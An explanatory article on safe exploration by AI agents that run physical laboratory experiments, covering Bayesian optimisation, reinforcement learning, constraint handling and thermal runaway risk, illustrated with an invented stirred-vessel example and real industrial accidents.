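# Safe exploration by AI agents that run physical experiments

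## Why trial and error is hazardous in a laboratory

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an artificial agent learn by trial and error without causing serious harm. The subject draws on statistics, control engineering and laboratory safety practice. The agent acts, observes the result and adjusts its next action. In a laboratory, it sets temperatures, flow rates and reagent mixtures, and robots carry out the experiment. A bad choice there can ruin a sample, break an instrument or start a reaction that nobody can stop, whereas a bad move in a computer game does no harm. The problem matters more now that software chooses experiments that people once chose.

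The usual setting is a self-driving laboratory, which joins automated equipment to software that uses past results to choose the next trial. A trial is one physical run of an experiment at chosen settings, and a campaign is the whole sequence of trials towards one goal. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls a laboratory self-driving when the choice of experiments and the interpretation of their results form a closed loop; he regards robots that work through a fixed list of experiments as mere automation. He traces the design to Eve, a 2015 drug-screening robot that grew out of his own earlier work, though Jan Żytkow and colleagues had connected an AI system directly to laboratory equipment in 1990.

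The loop has four steps: propose, run, measure, update. Suppose a stirred vessel holds one reagent and a pump feeds in another. Their reaction gives off heat, and a faster feed produces more of it. The contents must stay at or below 80 °C. (The vessel and its figures are invented.) The agent proposes a feed rate, the pump runs at that rate, instruments record the temperature and the yield, and the software revises its estimate of how yield depends on feed rate before the agent proposes another rate.

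Such loops now run at considerable scale, and in some of them a language model proposes the experiments. OpenAI and the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making a protein outside living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report over 580 plates and 36,000 reaction mixtures in six months, and a cost of $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a system named AutoDNA used 11,382 machine operations to write data into DNA and read it back without error, according to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, a Japanese account of the team's *Nature* paper of 4 November 2026.

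An agent can improve only by trying something new. The AutoDNA team's earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives a small example. The researchers asked the system to raise the yield of an enzymatic DNA synthesis and then to make it faster. Its agents changed a washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other reagents, which increased the yield per step from 93.0% to 98.0%. Then they shortened the reaction, a change they could test only by running it. The yield fell only slightly, to 97.8%, and they stopped. In the vessel, the equivalent test is to find out how fast the pump can run, and a wrong guess could cause a runaway reaction, in which the mixture produces heat faster than the cooling removes it.

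### Bayesian optimisation

Many self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation to propose the next trial. It is a method for finding good settings in few trials when there is no known formula for how the result depends on them. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, start from a simple model in which the experimenter chooses settings x, such as a temperature and a gas flow, and measures a result y = f(x) + ε. Here f is the true response and ε is noise, which covers instrument error, variation between samples and mistakes in automated analysis.

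The method keeps a statistical model of f, usually a Gaussian process. Where ordinary curve-fitting produces one curve, a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over all the curves that might be right. It needs two ingredients before the first trial. The prior mean is the result one would expect with no data. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the results at two settings, and this is where the assumption enters that similar settings give similar results. A common choice is

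k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the standard deviation before any data and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which two settings count as similar. A short length scale allows a jagged response, and a long one assumes a smooth response. After some trials the model gives a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every setting, tried or untried. Close to the settings already tried, σ is small. Far from them it climbs back towards s.

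Suppose that before any trial, the vessel's expected yield is 65% at every feed rate, with s = 10 percentage points and ℓ = 2 mL/min. One noise-free trial at 4 mL/min then gives 70%. The correlation between this trial and a candidate at distance d from it is ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), so the candidate's predicted yield has mean μ = 65 + 5ρ and standard deviation σ = 10√(1 − ρ²). At 5 mL/min, ρ is 0.88, which gives a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. At 9 mL/min, ρ is only 0.04, so the prediction is almost the same as before the trial.

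An acquisition function turns the mean and the standard deviation into one score, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the next trial. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, y_best, with a worse result counting as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)] = (μ − y_best)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − y_best)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. The upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, is simpler. The experimenter chooses κ, and a larger value leads to more exploration.

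| Candidate feed rate (illustrative) | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mL/min | 69.4% | 4.7 | 1.6 | 78.8 |
| 9 mL/min | 65.2% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 85.2 |

Both scores are highest at a pump rate of 9 mL/min, more than double the only rate anyone has tried. The model predicts a lower yield there, but the prediction is uncertain enough to outweigh that. If the standard deviation at 9 mL/min were 5 points instead of 10, its expected improvement would drop to about 0.5, below that of the short step to 5 mL/min. The method is meant to work this way. As Wakabayashi and Otsuka explain, a poorly known region may hold better conditions than any tested so far, and an optimiser that never tested it would get stuck.

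But neither formula includes temperature, so the scores are the same whether the vessel would reach 60 °C or 95 °C at 9 mL/min. And nobody has measured the temperature at the settings that score well for being unfamiliar, because nobody has tried them.

Bayesian optimisation ordinarily searches inside a range that people set beforehand, and a sensible chemist would set one that excludes a pump rate of 9 mL/min. If every setting in the range is harmless, so is the exploration. But a safe range that is still wide enough to be useful can be hard to set. A feed rate that is harmless with cold water in the cooling jacket may be dangerous with warm water, so a range that is safe for every combination of settings can easily be too small to contain the best ones. Some newer agents have no preset range at all. Wu and colleagues count it as a strength of AutoDNA that its agents build their own search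 space as they go, and the surfactant was one of the things the agents added to it. Constraint-aware acquisition functions, which include quantities such as the temperature in the score, offer a way to keep a wide range without treating all of it as harmless.

### Reinforcement learning

Bayesian optimisation suits experiments in which someone fixes the settings before the run and each run is expensive. It can need very few runs. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* cites a 2021 robotic system that optimised an enzyme assay after testing 7% of the possible combinations. But the pump could also change speed during a run, perhaps every ten seconds, in response to the thermometer. The agent would then have to learn a rule for choosing each action, which is what reinforcement learning is for.

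In reinforcement learning, the system is in some state at each moment. For a reaction vessel, the state might be the temperature and the volume fed so far. The agent takes an action, such as setting a pump speed. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was, such as the grams of product formed. A policy is the rule that assigns actions to states, and an episode is one run from start to finish. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the episode, so a slow start can be worthwhile if it leads to a better finish. Control engineers use much the same structure, but call the action an input and the policy a controller.

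The two methods overlap more than this suggests. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller on physical hardware, in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They argue that because the method adjusts a few numbers in a controller whose structure engineers already understand, it needs fewer interactions with the equipment than deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. In their teaching example, a cart that balances a pole, each trial lasts 30 seconds and the optimiser changes a single number between −10 and −2. A chemist could treat the pump the same way by writing a simple feedback rule with two adjustable numbers and testing each pair of values in one run. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when nobody can write such a rule and the agent can take a very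 large number of actions.

Those actions have to include some that the agent does not yet think are best, or it would never discover better ones. Under the textbook rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes the action it rates highest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one at random. For the vessel (again with illustrative figures), a one-hour run with an action every ten seconds contains 360 actions. If ε is 0.05, about 18 of them are random. Suppose one pump speed in ten is high enough to push the contents past 80 °C. The chance that at least one random action does so during a run is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)³⁶⁰, or about 84%.

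That calculation is rough because it assumes the vessel is equally close to its limit throughout the hour. Many algorithms for continuous controls explore more gently, by adding a little noise to the chosen action. This does no harm far from the limit, but near the limit a little noise may push the vessel past it. In either case, the randomness doesn't depend on the limit, and neither does the reward unless it includes the temperature. The usual way to state the problem properly is as a constrained Markov decision process, which measures each kind of harm separately and sets a limit on each.

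### Equipment that cannot be reset

An 84% chance of overheating per run would hardly matter in a simulator, because the program can restore the starting state exactly and let the agent try again. Even a million failures would use up only computing time. Researchers developed much of reinforcement learning under these conditions, which helps explain why random exploration became common.

A physical apparatus cannot always reset itself after a failure, even when nothing dangerous happens. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and bake powders overnight in search of new materials. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor bottle stops the whole sequence. The robots cannot always restart it, so a graduate student gets an alert and logs in from bed to check the laboratory's cameras. Each trial also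 uses up material, even if it yields no useful information.

The equipment also changes from one trial to the next. In the first round of the OpenAI and Ginkgo campaign, repeats of the same mixture on the same plate varied by more than 40%, until staff altered the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. The reactions were meant to incubate for 20 hours, but some sat for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent features of biological experiments. Drift is the most worrying of these for an agent near a limit. A feed rate that kept the vessel at 75 °C last month may not do so after deposits have built up in the cooling jacket, but the old measurement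 will still be in the data and will look just as reliable.

### Wasted trials and dangerous ones

Wakabayashi and Otsuka group several bad outcomes together: the target phase does not form (the furnace yields a different crystal from the one wanted), a film peels, a device shorts, the analysis fails, or the operation is unsafe. This grouping makes sense for optimisation, because each outcome can leave the optimiser without a usable number. But unsafe operation belongs in a separate category, because it can also injure people near the equipment.

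A feasibility constraint is a condition that a trial must meet to yield a usable result. A trial that produces the wrong crystal phase breaks this kind of constraint and is wasted. A safety constraint is a limit whose breach can harm people, equipment or surroundings. A reactor that exceeds its rated pressure breaks a safety constraint, as does the vessel at 81 °C. Some events can break both kinds. A shorted device normally means only a lost sample, but it also breaks a safety constraint if the short sends a damaging current through the measuring instrument.

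GPT-5's mistakes in the protein campaign were harmless, wasting one plate each. Smith and colleagues found 2 flawed plates among the 480 that the model designed across six rounds. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed. In the other, the model changed a required volume to make room for more reagents, and the total exceeded the 20 microlitres allowed per well. Software can check a known limit like this before a trial runs, and the team added the missing check to its validation code. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the purpose of that code as keeping out experiments that look plausible in text but that the robots cannot execute, which is a test of feasibility. The low error rate is therefore good evidence that a language model can fill plates competently, but very little evidence about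 how it would behave near a limit that could hurt someone.

No equivalent check exists for the pump. Where the vessel crosses 80 °C depends on the chemistry, the stirring and the state of the cooling jacket. Without a very good model of all three, the agent can find this boundary only by running trials, which makes it an unknown constraint. When an unknown constraint concerns feasibility, the agent can reasonably cross the boundary a few times, since a wasted trial still shows roughly where the boundary lies. When it concerns safety, the most informative trials are often the ones nobody wants to run. The software cannot distinguish these cases from the numbers alone. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026), Ginkgo's founders stress the related point that people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

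### How much failure a campaign can bear

People also have to decide how many failures are acceptable, and their choice changes the mathematical problem. Here f(x) is the yield at feed rate x, g(x) is the highest temperature the vessel reaches at that rate, and x₁ to x_T are the feed rates tried in a campaign of T trials.

In the most permissive version, constrained Bayesian optimisation, only the feed rate that the agent finally recommends must satisfy g(x) ≤ 80. Trials may exceed the limit. This suits work in which a failure ruins only a few wells on a 384-well plate. It is a poor fit for the vessel, because a trial at 95 °C exposes the glass and solvent to that temperature whatever the agent later recommends.

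A laboratory may instead allow a fixed number of failures, so that g(x_t) > 80 for at most B of the T trials. For example, someone with six replaceable sensor tips can burn out five and still have one left. The agent should risk failures where it would learn most from them, and become more careful as fewer remain. This limit counts all failures equally, whether the temperature reaches 81 °C or 140 °C, so it makes sense only where the worst possible failure is tolerable.

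The strictest version allows no failures, so g(x_t) ≤ 80 must hold for every trial, including the first. Since g is unknown, nobody can guarantee this, and the usual requirement is that it hold with high probability. This is safe Bayesian optimisation, which Stenger and colleagues trace in control and robotics to a 2016 study. The agent needs at least one setting that people already know to be safe, and it moves outwards from there only as far as the data support, as the SafeOpt algorithm does. The jump from 4 to 9 mL/min would not be allowed. The agent would go up to 4.5 or 5 mL/min, measure the temperature and then choose the next setting. If the best settings lay on the far side of a dangerous range, it would never reach them.

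## Setting the limits and the tolerated risk

Whichever version a laboratory chooses, people have to list the limits before the first trial, decide how to check each one, and set the highest acceptable probability of a breach over the whole campaign. They also have to decide whether to run the first trials in the real vessel or in something smaller and less dangerous.

### The vessel as an equation

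An equation for the stirred vessel makes these choices concrete (it is as invented as the vessel, and so is every figure that follows from it). Let T be the temperature of the contents in °C, u the feed rate in mL/min and t the time in minutes. Then

dT/dt = 2u − 0.1(T − 20)

The first term is the heat of the reaction, which warms the contents by 2 °C for each millilitre of reagent. The second is cooling by a jacket of water at 20 °C, which removes heat faster when the contents are hotter. The temperature stops changing when the two terms balance, at T = 20 + 20u. The contents therefore settle at 60 °C with a feed of 2 mL/min, and at the limit of 80 °C with 3 mL/min. The reagent is more concentrated here than in the earlier examples, so the rates of 4 mL/min and above used there are too fast.

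The contents take a while to warm up. If they start at 20 °C and the feed rate is u mL/min, their temperature after t minutes is 20 + 20u(1 − e^(−t/10)) °C. At 4 mL/min the temperature approaches 100 °C, but it is only 71 °C after ten minutes and passes 80 °C after about 14. A ten-minute trial would therefore make that feed rate look safe, so the limit has to apply to the highest temperature in a full-length run.

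The agent does not have this equation, so it has to work out the 3 mL/min boundary from the feed rates and temperatures it observes.

### Sorting the constraints

Different limits call for different methods. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) classifies constraints by four properties. Le Digabel and Wild designed the scheme for computationally demanding simulations, but it also applies to a laboratory if we replace "simulation" with "trial".

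A constraint is known if it can be checked without running a trial, and unknown if it can't. Software should apply the known constraints first, since that requires no trials. Le Digabel and Wild instead call a constraint "known" if it is stated in the problem, even if checking it requires a trial. In their sense, the 80 °C limit is known, although nobody knows which feed rates satisfy it.

Constraints also differ in whether a run shows how far inside or outside the limit it ended. If it does, the constraint is quantifiable, and the agent can fit a curve to the measurements. For example, if runs at 1 and 2 mL/min settle at 40 and 60 °C, this suggests that 3 mL/min will reach 80 °C. If a run gives only a yes or a no, the agent has to train a classifier instead. The same two runs would be recorded as "fine", and the data would give no sign of the limit until a run crossed it. This makes yes-or-no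 safety constraints much harder to explore, so it is often worth buying a sensor that measures the quantity instead.

Some cases fall in between. Le Digabel and Wild give the example of a program that the computer stops if it hasn't finished within 10 seconds. You can measure how much time was left when a run finishes, but not how long a stopped run would have taken. An interlock that stops the pump at 80 °C limits the vessel's data in the same way.

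The third property, whether a constraint is relaxable, needs more care. Le Digabel and Wild call a constraint relaxable if a run that violates it still gives meaningful results. The search may violate such a constraint along the way as long as the final answer satisfies it, but every point must satisfy an unrelaxable one. By this definition the 80 °C limit is relaxable, because a run at 85 °C still gives a valid measurement of the yield. Someone who applied the scheme literally would choose constrained Bayesian optimisation and let the agent overheat the vessel, because the definition is based only on whether the data are usable and doesn't separate wasted trials from dangerous ones. Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025) make this distinction explicit in *Anubis*. Their methods learn constraints from failed trials, and they assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic".

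Finally, a constraint may be hidden, meaning that it is missing from the problem given to the optimiser. A run may then fail without explanation, or a violation may pass unnoticed. Because nobody can check a hidden constraint in advance or say what to measure, Le Digabel and Wild put all hidden constraints in one class, which reduces the total from sixteen classes to nine.

The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* issue on runaway reactions (2016) describes an accident involving a hidden constraint. Researchers at the company that owned a dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, had found that the dye starts to decompose at 195 °C and releases heat, but nobody told the plant's operators. In 1998 a batch overheated, the decomposition began, and the explosion injured nine people. An agent that receives only a list of settings and a target is in the same position as those operators.

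| Limit (illustrative) | Can software check it first? | What a run shows | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ingredients fit in the vessel | Yes | Nothing new | Exclude every setting that breaks it |
| The contents stay at or below 80 °C | No | A temperature | Model the temperature and stay where the data support a safe prediction |
| The product forms the right crystal | No | Yes or no | Estimate the chance of success and accept some failures |
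| Two reagents form an unstable by-product, and nobody has listed this | No | At best, an unexplained failure | Have chemists review the reaction beforehand |

### Removing forbidden settings from the search

Known constraints are the easiest to deal with, though most optimisation software once handled only a fixed range for each setting. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reaction that can run at up to 100 °C in water but only up to 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran, where that solvent boils, so no single temperature range suits both.

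An extension of the planning program Gryffin lets the user write a short function that takes a proposed setting and returns "feasible" or "infeasible". Gryffin uses this function when it searches for the setting with the best acquisition score. It first draws settings at random from the full range and discards the infeasible ones until it has enough feasible ones. It then improves each of these in small steps and stops if a step would cross into the infeasible region. A second version uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates good candidates. When this produces an infeasible setting, the program moves it back to the boundary of the feasible region.

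Gryffin lets its model of the results follow the data more closely as trials accumulate. If the constraints leave only a fifth of the original range, the same number of trials covers it five times as densely, so Gryffin multiplies the trial count by five.

The researchers tested the method on eight mathematical functions with forbidden regions, repeating each optimisation 100 times. Every method they compared obeyed the constraints. This is a useful check on the code, but it is expected of programs that test every proposal against the constraints. The tests were more informative about efficiency. On the four functions with discrete settings, random search tried about half of the permitted settings before it found the best one, while the Bayesian methods tried far fewer. On the continuous functions, no method was always best. A rival program based on Gaussian processes did very well on smooth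 functions, and Gryffin did better on rugged ones.

A more realistic test involved attaching side groups to buckminsterfullerene, a carbon molecule used in organic solar cells. Two pumps each delivered up to 200 microlitres per minute, but the total had to stay between 10 and 310, and neither flow could be more than twice the other. These limits left about 40% of the possible pairs of flow rates. Gryffin stayed within these limits and reduced the cost of reagents faster than the alternatives, while all the methods quickly reached the target yield. The experiment was simulated, so it did not test whether real pumps would have delivered the requested flows.

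That gap matters near a safety limit. The version that moves candidates back to the boundary samples close to it, and a setting on the boundary has no margin. Suppose a user entered 3 mL/min as the known maximum flow into the vessel. If the pump delivered 5% more than its setting, an approved 3 mL/min would become 3.15, and the contents would settle at 83 °C. The constraint needs to allow for the pump's error, which lowers the highest permitted setting to about 2.85 mL/min.

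In another test, the rule was based on a prediction. The researchers searched 1,408 candidate molecules for flow batteries and allowed only the 959 that a program rated as very likely to be synthesisable. Whether a chemist can make a molecule is an unknown constraint. Replacing it with a computed score makes it possible to check in advance, but only if the score can be trusted. Relying on the score is reasonable when an error would lead only to a failed synthesis. An error would be much more serious for a reaction that might explode, because the software would treat a forbidden setting as approved.

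### Unreacted reagent and lost cooling

A limit on the measured temperature covers only runs in which the equipment works. Process-safety engineers also ask what would happen if the cooling failed, which they cannot determine from the measured temperature alone.

The vessel's equation assumes that reagent reacts as soon as it enters. Real reagents take time to react, so some unreacted material builds up in the vessel, which engineers call accumulation. This is harmless while the cooling works, but if the cooling fails, the accumulated reagent keeps reacting and nearly all of the heat it releases stays in the vessel. The European Commission notes that the resulting temperature increase is proportional to the amount of unreacted material.

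In the worst case, all the reagent reacts and no heat escapes. The contents then warm by the adiabatic temperature rise, ΔT_ad, which equals the heat released per kilogram divided by the specific heat capacity (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree). ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a guide from the Swiss chemical industry's expert commission on safety, gives 100 kJ/kg as a typical heat of reaction, enough to warm the contents by about 50 °C. A violent decomposition can release 2,000 kJ/kg, enough in theory to warm them by 1,000 °C.

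If only part of the reagent is unreacted when the cooling fails, only that part contributes. A safety lecture from Masaryk University (2020) gives the standard formula for the temperature that the intended reaction could then reach, the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction:

MTSR = T_p + X_ac × ΔT_ad

T_p is the temperature of the normal run and X_ac is the fraction of the reagent that has not yet reacted. If a run in the vessel uses 60 mL of reagent, the adiabatic rise at 2 °C per millilitre is 120 °C. If the run is at 60 °C and 25% of the reagent is unreacted when the cooling fails, the contents can reach 60 + 0.25 × 120 = 90 °C. With 5% unreacted, they would reach only 66 °C.

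These two runs look the same in normal operation. Once the accumulation has levelled off, reagent reacts as fast as it enters, so the thermometer reads 60 °C whether the vessel holds 3 mL or 15 mL of unreacted reagent. An agent could collect hundreds of temperature readings, all at least 20 °C below the limit, without learning anything about this hazard.

An agent that runs the vessel cooler as a precaution may increase the risk. ESCIS gives a rule of thumb that reaction rates rise two- to threefold with every 10 °C, so a cooler reaction is slower and leaves more reagent unreacted. *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that, for slow or strongly heat-producing reactions, the MTSR follows an S-shaped curve as the process temperature changes.

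The formula also assumes that the feed stops at once, a condition that Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* includes in its definition of the MTSR. If the pump kept running at 2 mL/min, the new reagent could add up to 4 °C per minute as it reacted. The magazine Industria Química remarks that the first temperature rise would often cause no more than a scare, but that it can set off side reactions. This happened in Paterson, where the runaway of the intended reaction heated the dye until it decomposed. Heat production grows exponentially with temperature while cooling grows only in proportion to it, so once a reaction produces heat slightly faster than cooling removes it, the gap tends to widen.

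Finding the numbers for these formulas takes separate work before the campaign. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends a procedure that doesn't involve an optimiser. It starts with a literature survey and calculations, which HSE says are no substitute for testing. The next steps are screening tests on a few milligrams of material to find the temperatures at which it decomposes, an analysis of which equipment failures could cause overheating, and tests in an insulated calorimeter that simulate a runaway reaction in a plant.

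The laboratory can use their results to require that the MTSR stay at or below 80 °C, which is a better constraint than a limit on the measured temperature alone. At 60 °C, this allows at most 10 mL of unreacted reagent. The agent then needs an estimate of the unreacted amount during the run, for example from comparing the heat released so far with the amount of reagent fed.

A simpler option for a small vessel is to limit the total reagent. If each run starts at 20 °C and uses no more than 30 mL, the intended reaction cannot heat the contents past 20 + 30 × 2 = 80 °C, even if all the reagent reacts at once with no cooling. This replaces an unknown constraint that is hard to handle with a known one that software can easily check before the trial. The batches are smaller, and the 80 °C bound holds only if the assumed heat of reaction is correct and no other reaction starts below that temperature.

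### From one trial to a whole campaign

Most limits cannot be made this secure, so some chance of a breach remains in each trial. These chances add up over a campaign, as those of the random pump speeds did over a single run. With probability p of a breach in each of n independent trials, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 5% risk of a breach per trial, which matches the error rate scientists are used to accepting, gives a 92% chance of at least one breach over 50 trials. To keep the risk for the whole campaign at 1%, each trial can have only about a 0.02% risk, or one in 5,000.

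This makes the agent much more cautious. Suppose its predictions of the vessel's peak temperature have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 °C. At a 5% risk per trial, it may choose settings with a predicted peak of up to 73.4 °C, which allows a feed rate of up to 2.67 mL/min. At 0.02%, the highest allowed prediction falls to 65.8 °C, which lowers the maximum feed rate by about a seventh, to 2.29 mL/min. The stricter rule also relies on the far tail of the error distribution, where the agent has hardly any data. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the true risk could be many times 0.02%.

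The tolerated risk can vary between trials. The chance of at least one breach is never greater than the sum of the chances for the individual trials, whether or not they are independent. A laboratory could therefore allow a 0.1% risk in each of ten exploratory trials and run the other forty at settings with practically no risk, and the total would still be at most 1%. This is more sensible than spreading the risk evenly, because the agent learns little about the boundary from repeating familiar settings.

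The independence of laboratory trials is often doubtful. A thermometer that reads 5 °C too low affects every trial that uses it. In the extreme case, a 5% chance of a bad thermometer means a 5% chance that all 50 trials breach the limit and a 95% chance that none do. The chance of at least one breach is then 5%, compared with 92% for independent trials that each have a 5% chance of a breach, but the average number of breaches is 2.5 in both cases. People who choose a tolerated risk should therefore say whether they care about any breach at all or about the total number, and look for faults that all the trials share.

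It is also hard to know p, because a rate of one in 5,000 is far too low for a campaign of 50 trials to reveal. Near misses provide some evidence, if anyone examines them. At the Paterson plant, temperature control had gone wrong in eight of the previous 32 batches, and nobody had analysed why. ESCIS argues that people can estimate the consequences of a process failure quite reliably, but that finding every chain of events that could lead to one, and estimating how probable each chain is, is considerably harder. It concludes that designers should limit the consequences first, and rely less on measures that only make an accident less likely.

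### Lowering the stakes first

The most direct way to limit the consequences is to use less material. Ten millilitres of reagent can release only a sixth as much heat as sixty, and a breach in a tiny vessel behind a screen may only crack some glass. An agent could explore freely at this scale and test only the promising settings at full scale.

But small vessels also cool better. The heat a reaction produces depends on its volume, the heat it loses depends on the area of the vessel walls, and volume grows faster than area as vessels get larger. A vessel half as tall and half as wide as the example holds an eighth of the liquid but has a quarter of the wall area, so each millilitre cools twice as fast. If the feed is also cut to an eighth, a run equivalent to 4 mL/min in the full-size vessel settles at 60 °C instead of 100 °C. An agent that expected the full-size vessel to reach the same temperature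 as the small one would conclude that the run stays 20 °C below the limit, when it would actually exceed the limit by 20 °C.

MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, made a mistake of this kind in 2004. According to the European Commission, the company had developed a process that worked perfectly in a 30-gallon reactor, and then moved it to a 4,000-gallon vessel. If the two had the same shape, the larger one had about a fifth as much wall per gallon through which to lose heat. The small-scale results were accurate, but they did not show that the larger vessel could lose heat fast enough. The staff had also added ingredients in stages in their first test batches, but in production they added the reactants and catalyst all at once. The reaction ran away and released a toxic, flammable cloud that forced nearly 200 families to leave their homes.

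A laboratory can also replace an expensive measurement with a cheaper one. In multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, the agent chooses both the settings and the source of information, such as a calculation, a quick scan or a full test. One model covers all the sources and estimates how they are related. Wakabayashi and Otsuka set out a simple rule that divides each possible action's acquisition score by its cost. If a trial in the small vessel costs an eighth as much as one at full size, the agent chooses the small vessel unless the large one scores more than eight times as high.

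Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn that repeated use of a weakly related or strongly biased source can use up the budget without improving the result. They cite a battery study in which small coin cells stood in for larger pouch cells. That may work well for comparing electrode materials, but a small cell stores less energy and sheds heat more easily, so it is a poor guide to whether the larger one will overheat. A laboratory therefore needs to check separately whether a source is good enough for the objective and for the safety constraint. The cost in their rule also covers only time and resources. Unless someone adds possible harm to it, the agent will not count the danger of a full-size trial against running it.

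Simulated trials carry no danger, but their results depend on the simulator's accuracy. The fullerene test by Hickman and colleagues used a neural network trained on measurements from an earlier experiment, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with data held back from training. That is good evidence that the network can predict results between measured points, but much weaker evidence that it can do so outside the measured range, where dangerous conditions often lie because experimenters normally avoid them. A simulator based on equations can leave out important effects. In the vessel's equation, the heat released depends only on the feed rate, so the reaction doesn't speed up as it gets hotter. An agent trained on that equation would learn that an overshoot is mild and that turning down the pump always fixes it.

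Past data from similar equipment can slow the search, even though they look safer to rely on because they come from real experiments. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for magnetic alloys in which earlier data on one property helped the model, but data on another, used alone, made it worse. They recommend comparing any model that uses earlier data with one trained only on the current task.

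A common safety problem is that past experience comes from milder conditions. Staff at a chemical plant in Himeji, Japan, usually kept only small volumes of acrylic acid in one tank, and had stopped earlier unwanted reactions by spraying water. In 2012 they filled the tank for a test. The acid in the upper part stayed hot and began to react, and the tank had too few thermometers for staff to detect this. Water did not stop the reaction this time, and the tank exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people.

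Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest repeating reference conditions to detect drift in the equipment. For the vessel, a run at 1 mL/min should settle at 40 °C. If it settles at 45 °C because the jacket now removes less heat, the contents will reach 80 °C at 2.4 mL/min instead of 3 mL/min. In that case, the agent should not start from the old measurements.

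## Optimising when some trials may fail

Many failures waste only an afternoon and some reagent. Suppose the vessel's product is useful in only one crystal form, and some feed rates produce the wrong one. A 30 mL cap on the total reagent keeps the intended reaction from overheating the contents. If a batch has the wrong crystals, someone throws it away and the agent tries another feed rate. Constrained Bayesian optimisation suits this kind of work because it allows some trials to fail.

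If a failed batch is left out of the data because it has no usable yield, the yield model and acquisition scores don't change, so the optimiser proposes the same feed rate again. Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, warn that narrowing the search range to avoid failures may exclude the best settings.

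### A second model for feasibility

Constrained Bayesian optimisation maximises the yield, f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where g measures how far a trial falls outside the feasibility constraint. It usually fits one model to the results of the successful trials and a second to whatever determines success.

If an instrument measures that margin, the second model can be another Gaussian process. Suppose a batch may contain at most 5% of the wrong crystal, and an X-ray measurement gives the percentage. Then g is the percentage minus 5. The model predicts it with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, and the probability of success is

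P(feasible at x) = P(g(x) ≤ 0) = Φ(−μ_g(x)/σ_g(x))

If the limit is 5% of the wrong crystal, a setting with a predicted 3% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a probability of success of Φ(1), or 84%. Raising the standard deviation to 4 points lowers that probability to 69%. For a setting with a predicted 7%, the same increase raises the probability from 16% to 31%. A poorly known setting can therefore look more acceptable than one known to be bad. This is helpful when failures do little harm, because it keeps regions from being ruled out too early.

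When there are several constraints, the usual method multiplies the probabilities of meeting each one, which assumes that failures are independent. Wakabayashi and Otsuka cite a search for faster growth of silicon films that had to keep five measures of film quality within set ranges. If each measure had a 90% chance of staying in range, the product would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. But if one impurity caused all five kinds of failure, the true probability of meeting all five constraints could be as high as 90%, and the optimiser would needlessly avoid a good setting.

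Often a trial gives only a pass or a fail, so the second model has to be a classifier. A Gaussian process classifier takes an ordinary Gaussian process h(x), which can have any value, and converts it into a probability of passing with an S-shaped function such as 1/(1 + e^(−h)). A value of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Fitting h to a list of passes and fails has no exact solution, so the software uses an approximation. Wakabayashi and colleagues found that with their approximation, the probabilities stayed well below 1 around successful trials and well above 0 around failures.

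Roboticists call this kind of constraint a crash constraint, because a robot that falls over produces no performance score. A suitable penalty for a fall is hard to choose, so *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) instead fits a single Gaussian process to both the measured rewards and the failure labels. Its experiments include a four-legged robot learning to jump.

### Scoring a candidate that may fail

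An improvement is useful only if the trial succeeds. If the errors of the two models are independent, the average useful improvement is the product

EI(x) × P(feasible at x)

where the best result so far, y_best, comes from successful trials only. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, credit this score to a 2014 paper by Gardner and colleagues, *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints*. Gelbart and colleagues proposed a similar weighting in the same year for problems in which the experimenter can test feasibility and performance separately.

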